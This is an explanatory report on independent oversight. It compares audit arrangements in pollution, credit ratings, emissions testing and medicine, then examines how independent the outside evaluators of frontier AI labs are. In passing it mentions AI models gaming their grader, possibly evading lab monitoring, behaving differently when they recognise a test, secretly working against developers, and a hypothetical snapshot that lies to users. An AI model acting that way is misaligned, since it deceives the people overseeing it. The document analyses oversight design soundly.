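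| Who authorises | NRC | FAA, which delegates many of the detailed findings | FDA |
| Who pays | The owner pays for its own tests, and fees from owners fund most of the NRC | The manufacturer pays the staff who act for the FAA, and taxes fund most of the FAA | The company pays for the trials, and fees fund much of the FDA's drug work |

Brundage and colleagues warn against AI companies "checking their own homework". Makers in aviation, nuclear power and medicine do check much of their own work, but they don't have exclusive control of the record and can't approve the product themselves.

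Of the three fields, aviation left the maker the most control over the record, and the 737 MAX shows the result. The FAA could have refused to certify the plane, but it could not act on a simulator test it had never heard about. In 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission had read its experts' warning but approved the reactor anyway because it wanted the reactor built. Taking away an interested party's control over only the record or only the approval would have fixed just one of these cases.

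Frontier labs would find it hard to move as slowly as these systems do. The FDA takes most of a year to review an ordinary new drug application, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after confirming its most serious rating for hacking ability. But some of the methods take much less time. Registering a test before running it takes an afternoon, and an inspector who already works on site doesn't have to negotiate access for each new model.

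## Does separating the roles change what gets reported?

Barings, Enron and the 737 MAX are evidence for dividing the roles, but people study them because they went badly wrong. They can't show how often an undivided arrangement works well, or how much better a divided one would have done. A few researchers have compared the two arrangements more directly, and the best comparison involved polluting factories in western India.

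### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's water and air, and sends the results to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The rules already had safeguards on paper, since no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

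The researchers worked with the regulator and took all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of them at random for a new system:

- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
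- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories went on hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges made the same surprise re-checks at a sample of these factories, so the researchers could compare what auditors had reported with the factories' actual emissions to air and water.

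Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the re-checks were above it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where only 19% of the re-checks fell. If factories had been reducing their pollution to just below the limit, the re-checks would have clustered there too.

Across all pollutants, about 56 of every 100 readings at factories under the old system were within the limits when re-checked. Auditors reported another 29 as within the limits when they were not. Under the new system, these false passes fell to about 5 of every 100 readings.

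Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported more violations at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so the improvement can't have come only from more honest firms joining the new system. This is good evidence for treating a conflict of interest as a result of the auditor's relationship with the factory rather than the auditor's character.

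About six months after the last audits, the factories under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Limiting the influence of a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group reduces that difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

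The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Honest reports seem to have changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

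### Which part of the reform did the work

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately and doubted that some would work alone. A fixed fee from a central fund does little if the factory can still choose a lenient auditor, and randomly assigning auditors does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe.

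The timing suggests that the bonus made a difference. Over the first year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system drifted down, probably because the factories were getting cleaner. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The evidence that the re-checks mattered is weaker. Audit firms that had recently been re-checked at a factory under the old system became more accurate at other such factories, presumably because they realised they could be re-checked again. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else might explain the results.

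Of the experiment's measures, only random assignment and the central fund took the recording role away from the factory. The re-checks added independent verification, and the bonus gave auditors a reason to report accurately. The experiment therefore doesn't show that separating the roles alone would cut false reports by 80%. A regulator that copied the separation but left out the re-checks might see a much smaller reduction.

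Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results cover only two years, and that the re-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefit at $7,300.

### Who pays for a bond rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these judgements. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

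*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds from 1971 to 1978. Before S&P switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did, on average. Afterwards, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy probably doesn't explain the rise, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

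S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. That lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the borrower $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring high fees, where it had more to gain from a satisfied issuer, and for bonds of lower credit quality (as Jiang and colleagues specify in the journal version), where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

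The higher ratings may have been more accurate, because a company that hires an agency might show it private information, such as its plans and forecasts. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same two changes and found that the agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely in predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also tended to go to companies that later earned higher profits.

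The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found could reflect pressure for good ratings, better information, or both. Weaker borrowers have the strongest reason to press for a good rating, but private information is probably also most useful for judging them. An agency could become better at telling a risky bond from a safe one while being slightly too generous to both. An AI lab's chosen evaluator may be in the same position, since a lab will probably show more to an organisation it has hired and trusts.

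A company's freedom to choose its rater can matter as much as the fact that it pays the rater. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, found that companies often delayed an unfavourable rating until after they had sold the bond. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default later. Investors partly protected themselves by demanding a higher interest rate on such bonds, as the sceptical readers in the disclosure models would. But ratings shopping was worst for complex bonds, which are harder to rate, and frontier models are probably harder still.

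### Emissions testers who compete for customers

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. Because the state fixes the price of the test, garages can compete by being lenient but not by charging less. A driver whose car passes is more likely to come back for repairs, which are worth far more to the garage than the test fee of $11 or $27. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the following year.

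Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They compared pass rates for similar cars at facilities with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles. Each extra competitor was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, this means that roughly one in 80 cars that would have failed passes instead. The effect of the first competitor was probably about three times as large.

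Busy areas differ from quiet ones in many ways, so the researchers looked for places where competition should have no effect.

| Comparison | What happened to the pass rate as nearby competitors increased |
|---|---|
| Garages open to the public | Rose |
| Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles | No increase |
| Cars from 2000 or earlier, whose test is easier to manipulate | Rose by about 0.25 points per competitor |
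| Cars from 2001 or later, under a stricter test | Almost no change |
| Garages in their first year | Rose by about 0.29 points per competitor |
| Luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages | Almost no change |

All six results fit the idea that garages bend the rules to keep customers. The most useful result for AI is the contrast between older and newer cars. A mechanic could erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but the car then had to be driven for a while before its computer completed its self-checks. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on an older car but only one on a newer car. That small reduction in the tester's discretion removed nearly all of the measured effect of competition. So even if nobody can change who pays the evaluator, a test that leaves less to the evaluator's discretion may help.

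Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't be sure competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open. Mechanics in crowded areas might also learn tricks from each other, though that doesn't easily explain why luxury cars were different. The estimate also covers only the effect of more rivals, and a garage with no rival nearby still takes its customer's money and wants the repair work. The researchers estimate that competition led garages to pass about 39,000 extra cars in four years, or about 2% of the number that failed. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York had estimated that testers fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

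### Sponsors and registers in medicine

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* is a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. They found that industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. The sponsored studies did not have obviously worse methods, and were more often properly blinded.

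Companies might pick more promising drugs to test. But even in a well-run trial, they can also test a drug against a weak alternative, choose a flattering outcome or leave unfavourable results unpublished. The comparison doesn't distinguish good judgement about drugs from bias in the reporting. It also doesn't show what would happen if a company kept funding trials but lost control of some of these choices.

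Public registration requires a company to name a trial's main outcome in advance, so it can't choose one after seeing the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two did. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

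Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. Without a registered main outcome, their researchers could have presented that benefit as the main result, and the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000. Industry money doesn't explain the fall in the success rate, since companies contributed funds or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials.

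A drop from 57% to 8% is too large to credit to registration alone. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, so a new drug had less room to help. The institute had also become much more involved in designing and running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin mention both and say they can't establish a cause.

The later trials also tended to use different main outcomes. By a rough count of the published list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a measurement such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. The rest counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, which are harder to improve. This explains only part of the fall in successes, because even among the trials that counted events, successes fell from 7 out of 14 to 1 out of 21.

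Broader studies have found a much smaller effect, or none. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, compared trials of the same treatment, using 322 trials from many fields of medicine. Trials registered late or not at all tended to show larger benefits. If trials registered on time found that a drug cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, the others would typically have found a cut of about 35%. But the difference fell just short of statistical significance, so chance could explain it. Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Trial Registration and Positive Study Findings*, found little evidence that registered and unregistered trials differed in how often they reported positive findings.

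One reason for the weak results may be that many researchers ignored the medical journals' rule that trials be registered in advance. In the sample of Dechartres and colleagues, only about half of the trials that started after the rule took effect in July 2005 were registered on time. Some researchers registered only after collecting all the data on their main outcome, when they could have chosen that outcome based on the results. A register of AI tests would have the same weakness if labs could add entries after seeing their scores.

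### When more checkers make things worse

Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known argument against relying on extra checkers in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he considered whether more guards would make nuclear sites safer. Engineers often add a backup on the assumption that it will fail independently of the main system, but Sagan argued that this can go wrong in several ways.

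An added safeguard can create a new danger. The Lake Erie reactor that divided the Atomic Energy Commission in 1956 partly melted in 1966, after a metal plate added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant. If each guard at a site has a 1% chance of secretly working for a thief, and one traitor is enough to let the thief in, the risk rises from 1% with one guard to nearly 10% with ten. Similarly, each outside evaluator who holds a copy of a model's weights gives a thief one more place to try to steal them.

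People also try less hard when they think someone else is checking the same work. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80% of serious errors. If a second reviewer joins and each relaxes enough to catch only half, together they will catch 75%, fewer than the first reviewer caught alone, even if each misses errors independently of the other.

Even when the extra checks work, managers may respond by taking more risk. If a lab's staff were worried about a problem in a model, the lab might release it rather than delay it because two outside groups had looked at it, even though neither had tested for that problem.

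Sagan's argument is based on cases, so it shows how redundancy can fail but not how often. It applies most strongly to adding people who all do the same job. In Gujarat, the re-checkers did a different job from the auditors, and the auditors knew that a careless reading could cost them money, which left much less room for either group to rely on the other. Sagan's argument therefore applies more to a lab that invites three evaluators to read the same report than to a lab that has one evaluator run the tests and another repeat a sample.

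### How much of this applies to AI labs

The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, where auditors made up numbers, a kind of misreporting that nobody has documented at the frontier labs. The best-documented faults in the labs' reports are miscounts, leading questions and omissions. A reform that stopped fabrication would not necessarily stop these, so the 80% from Gujarat is not a sound forecast for AI. Medical registration deals with a much more similar problem, the choice of which result to present, but the evidence that it works is weaker.

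The finding that the same firms behaved differently under different arrangements probably applies to AI evaluation too. It doesn't depend on anything specific to pollution, and the studies of ratings and emissions tests also support it. Evaluators whom a lab chooses and pays are likely to favour the lab slightly, however honest they are, and to favour it more when a test leaves more to their judgement.

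Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly. An evaluator would also spend much of a short assignment learning how the lab's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for this reason. A lab's critics could reasonably settle for an evaluator that is chosen by someone other than the lab and stays for two or three years.

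A second team can re-check an evaluation even after newer models appear, because a saved checkpoint stays the same and the team can run the same test on it a week or a year later. A factory's smoke, by contrast, changes from day to day, so even an honest auditor and an honest re-checker will get different readings. But a re-check of a model may come too late to matter. Anthropic, for example, already had better models by the time METR's review of its August risk report appeared. A re-check could still affect how much people trust the evaluator's next result, which is how the Gujarat bonus worked.

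A more serious problem is that AI evaluations have no agreed true value. In Gujarat, the auditors and re-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same equipment, and the law set the limit. If two teams test a model for hacking ability and one misses an attack that the other finds, it may have been careless or had less time. Even the choice of scoring rule can change the result, as it did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. If evaluators got a bonus for agreeing with the re-check, they would learn to guess the re-checker's result, whether or not it was right.

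An evaluator with the logs could still settle narrower factual questions by re-checking, such as whether the lab ran the test it described, on the checkpoint it named, with the number of attempts it reported. A client could judge how hard a team looked by planting known faults, as with automated graders, and paying the team according to how many it finds. No one appears to have run a randomised trial of either method on AI evaluators, although a lab that tests dozens of checkpoints a year has enough checkpoints for one.

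## How independent are the outside evaluators of AI labs?

Under the reformed system in Gujarat, factories neither chose their auditors nor paid them directly. Outside evaluators of AI labs have weaker safeguards for their independence. The lab usually chooses them, decides what they may see and can remove confidential material from what they publish. Some also accept payment from the lab or have staff who used to work there. But several evaluators now publish the terms of their agreements, so readers can judge them.

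### Who chooses the evaluator

A lab normally invites its own evaluators. For a programme it announced on 16 November 2026, OpenAI chose METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what goes on inside models.

OpenAI can also turn down individual evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) says that every team member needs OpenAI's approval before the work starts, and that OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but a lab could use the same power to exclude someone known for finding problems.

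There is little sign that OpenAI sought lenient evaluators. METR had investigated the July incident, and Apollo had helped show that OpenAI's o3 became more inclined to please its grader during training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of all four choices but thought Goodfire's job looked a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also relayed a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

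The lab also has a large say in what is evaluated, which may matter more than its choice of evaluator. Kamenica and Gentzkow's honest prosecutor gained from this kind of choice. OpenAI lets METR set its own priorities, but the first phase covers only one training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning. If the worst problem is elsewhere, METR could do excellent work and still miss it.

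### Who pays

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline payment. Apollo Research generally asks for the market rate because it believes evaluators should earn a fair income from their work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses grants and investments from the labs it evaluates, and takes anyone with a financial interest in a lab off that lab's evaluation.

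Transluce is taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide equipment and desks. METR relies on donors and reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate frontier AI. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading supplier. Arthur Andersen had a similar problem when it audited Enron while also selling it consulting.

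Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators are stricter than this arrangement might suggest. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets that standard will depend on how much of its evaluation business comes from Anthropic. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund this work.

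An evaluator that refuses a lab's money can still depend on the lab in other ways. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It disclosed that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions. For example, METR was fairly reluctant to contest redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main question.

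An evaluator should leave out claims it can't defend, but if it drops weak claims more readily when they are unflattering, its report will be slightly too favorable to the lab. METR has no fee to lose, but it can't test an internal model without a lab's permission, so the prospect of future access can influence it in much the same way as a fee.

### From remote tests to embedded assessments

Until recently, an outside evaluator typically got remote access to a nearly finished model, sometimes for less than a week before release. METR got more than this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and told METR about internal incidents. But METR said it couldn't rule out that OpenAI's models were simply getting better at evading the company's monitoring. Checking that would have required deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

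Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why testing the final checkpoint isn't enough. A lab may use a model internally for a long time before releasing it, and some of the worst risks could arise then. Many risks depend on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model in use, so testing the model alone won't reveal them. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. An evaluator who waited for the finished model would have been too late for the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

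In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators have access to the lab's internal systems, staff and documents. In an early example in March 2026, one METR employee worked inside Anthropic to test its monitoring. The test revealed weaknesses, but METR judged in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it would have been very hard for the models of the time to defeat the monitoring.

Support for outside evaluation of AI labs grew considerably after the Hugging Face attack. Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. On 12 September Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Companies that signed a White House accord on AI also pledged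 to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

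By 5 November METR had published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its conclusions were less reassuring than the company's public statement. This is good evidence that an evaluator can contradict the lab that invited it. But six people can examine only a small part of a frontier lab, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, disputes Amodei's comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank, because a bank can't remove supervisors whose questions it dislikes. Gyges argues that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it, that METR has too few staff, and that its ties are too close for it to count as independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre shared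 with some lab staff.

The objection about authority is the strongest, because it would apply even if METR's staff had never met anyone from Anthropic. The objection about social ties is fair by the standards of company auditing, where an auditor must also appear independent. But METR's published disagreements with Anthropic make it hard to accept Gyges's further suggestion that embedding METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

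### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) introduced these four projects:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run, including anything OpenAI's own tests missed; a second project on monitoring is under discussion | Its findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
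| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for a higher score | A report covering released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some of its findings as the work goes on |

Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models (at least one internal), selected safety tests and a large number of past transcripts. Its staff can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

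Access to employees is limited too. Apollo can talk freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

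An approved list of interviewees matters most when the evaluator doesn't know what to look for. Suppose that three of a lab's 300 researchers know about a serious fault, and an evaluator can interview 30 people. If the lab picks the 30 at random, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them knows about the fault. If the lab picks people who work on the agreed subject and the fault lies elsewhere, the chance may be close to zero, even if the lab isn't trying to hide the fault. An evaluator who could search the company's messages might find the fault without knowing whom to ask.

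Critics argue that these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Transluce also said that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's, but it did not endorse Korbak's claim about OpenAI's motive.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access is deep where it matters most, covering sensitive tools and models that bear on important safety claims. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

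Labs have good reasons to limit what outsiders can see. Every extra person with access adds a risk of leaks, and an evaluator's security may be weaker than the lab's. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A narrow project can also be valuable, because METR will be able to test checkpoints from the middle of a training run, which an evaluator with only the finished model could not do.

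But OpenAI promised something different, and the difference matters in practice. Some of the most serious lapses at the labs have occurred where few people would have thought to look. For instance, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months. An evaluator whose agreement covered only a training run would have had no reason to examine those conversations. An employee with ordinary access to colleagues and messages might have heard about the problem.

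Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September, before OpenAI announced the agreements, that such assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Only one of the new arrangements has produced a major report so far, so it is too early to judge most of them.

### Who controls what an evaluator publishes

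METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR understood informally that the team would check for confidential information and intellectual property, but would not approve its conclusions about risk. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR was also free to publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that had since become public.

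OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR pointed this out itself and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It defended the arrangement as a useful trial of outside evaluation, and thought it reasonable for labs to check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal technical secrets.

METR's account covers what happened after OpenAI received the draft, but a veto can also influence how the draft is written. An evaluator who knows that the lab can block the post may choose the milder of two defensible descriptions of a finding without thinking much about it. There is no evidence that METR did this with Sol, but comparing the draft with the published post would not reveal it, because the draft would already contain the milder wording.

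Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 contain similar terms. Evaluators had to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. They also had to keep confidential anything they discovered by using an unreleased model, including individual snapshots. Under that wording, if an evaluator found that a snapshot often lied to users and OpenAI retrained the model before release, the evaluator would still need permission to describe the problem, because that snapshot was never released. The same would be true of a model that OpenAI only ever used internally.

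METR had already negotiated better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, a month before the Sol post. The four companies had no right to approve the public version, though they could remove or anonymise their own confidential information. Any of them could also have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined, saw its results and left. The same doubt protects managers who stay silent in Dye's model. METR acknowledged that the exercise, a pilot, was not designed to provide robust accountability.

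More recent agreements let evaluators tell readers about the restrictions on them:

| Evaluation | What the lab can do | What the evaluator can reveal about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Approve the post, and block conclusions that depend on non-public information | That OpenAI had this power |
| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research | Remove any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended heavily on them |
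| Apollo at OpenAI | Request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Request removal of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions in a meaningful way |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of Apollo's agreement. It helps because readers can be suspicious of a gap only if they know it exists. A lab that removed a finding just to avoid embarrassment would risk having the evaluator describe the gap.

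Knowing that a report has been redacted doesn't help readers work out what was removed. In METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. But METR did publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are missing.

Transluce has a partial solution. It will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, and it can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. The committee can stop a release, but its members belong to the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

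Apollo's agreement has an extra rule about what its staff learn in conversation. If an OpenAI employee mentions, for example, that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks in October, Apollo can't publish this until it either confirms the fact independently, perhaps from the logs, or obtains a formal statement (an "attestation") from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

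Employees can be wrong or out of date, so some confirmation of what they say is reasonable. But the remarks an evaluator most needs to follow up are often about things that left no record, such as a manager telling people to stop a test early. In those cases, OpenAI would in effect decide whether readers hear about it.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give software companies this time, because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. A delay is harder to justify when evaluators find that a lab has misjudged a risk, because there may be no weakness for attackers to exploit, and people may be relying on the mistaken judgement in the meantime.

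### Where evaluators come from and where they go next

People who can test a frontier model well often learned how at a frontier lab, and the labs are eager to hire them. An evaluator who used to work at a lab may be more sympathetic to former colleagues, but may also know where to look for problems. An evaluator who hopes to work at the lab next has a reason to soften criticism of it.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. For example, the lab must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. AEF-1 comes with a checklist, which METR has used in its reports and Transluce will use for its OpenAI pilot.

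Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on 3 December, identifies several gaps in the standard:

- The checklist asks whether staff currently work for the lab or a direct competitor. It doesn't ask about people who have just left, past consulting or job offers.
- A rival lab could control an evaluator without breaking the rule about control, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival owned.
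- The checklist would not catch an evaluator who gave shares in the lab to a sister.
- An evaluator may soften a report for fear of losing access next time, which AEF-1 cannot prevent.
- An evaluator's donors may have stakes in AI companies that nobody has disclosed.

Some outside evaluators have had ties to the labs they assess or to those labs' competitors. One person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, yet the checklist truthfully recorded that nobody on the team was working for Anthropic at the same time. Another METR researcher had worked at OpenAI before contributing to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention this. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. If Anthropic still owns its shares, a company it partly owns will be working inside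 its main competitor.

People involved in the forum had responded to an earlier post about its members' ties to the industry by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. That response is weaker now that he has gone through the document. METR's own report offers a better one. The checklist missed the conflict, but METR disclosed the job talks alongside the checklist, which is how Bak-Coleman could cite them.

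His stronger claim, that the evaluations are "clearly captured", goes beyond his evidence. He documents relationships, but none of these cases shows that a relationship changed a finding, and parts of METR's assessment of Anthropic were unwelcome despite the job talks. But the Gujarat experiment found large differences between arrangements, and those differences would have been very hard to see in any single audit. Readers therefore have good reason to want the relationships on record even if each evaluator behaves well.

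Other fields already have rules for most of these gaps. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. US heart associations let a panel member with ties to a competing company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. OpenAI's protocols for its November agreements also include a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

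Disclosure rules would place very little burden on AI evaluators. Strict bans are a harder choice, because few people can do the work and a four-year ban on former lab employees would exclude some of the best. A reasonable compromise would let former employees advise on a lab's evaluation but not lead it, and would require anyone who opens job talks with the lab to step aside. No such rule can remove an evaluator's fear of losing access, because someone other than the lab would have to guarantee future access.

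### The AI Assurance Levels

"Independently evaluated" can describe a week of remote testing or several months of work inside a company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such evaluations. The levels grade how much confidence an audit can support, based largely on how much the auditor sees and how much it has to take on trust.

| Level | Kind of audit | What readers still have to trust |
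|---|---|---|
| 1 | A time-limited audit of particular AI systems, roughly the best of current practice | Much of what the company tells the auditor |
| 2 | A broader review of the company, with much more non-public information | Less of what the company says, but still that it isn't deliberately deceiving the auditor |
| 3 | A longer and deeper audit that would make serious deception difficult | That the company has not gone to great lengths to deceive |
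| 4 | Continuous verification that should hold up even against determined deception | Very little about the company itself |

Suppose a lab tells an auditor that it has no secret model more capable than the ones it has described. A level 1 auditor would probably simply record the statement. A level 2 auditor might compare it with internal documents and interviews. An auditor at the top level would need its own way to account for the lab's computing power, so that a large hidden training run would show up as missing capacity. That level of assurance might be enough for rival countries checking on each other under a treaty.

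Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The top two levels need methods that auditors don't yet have. METR's test of Sol seems close to level 1, while its work inside Anthropic has some features of level 2. OpenAI's agreements are harder to place because they give deep access to a few subjects and little or none to the rest of the company.

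The scale should make it harder for a lab to present a light review as a thorough one. But it measures an audit's depth much better than the auditor's independence, and an evaluator with excellent access could still worry about losing it. Staff from Apollo, METR and Transluce helped write the proposal. They know the subject well, and their organisations would benefit if labs had to buy or host more audits.

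### What the labs do with the findings

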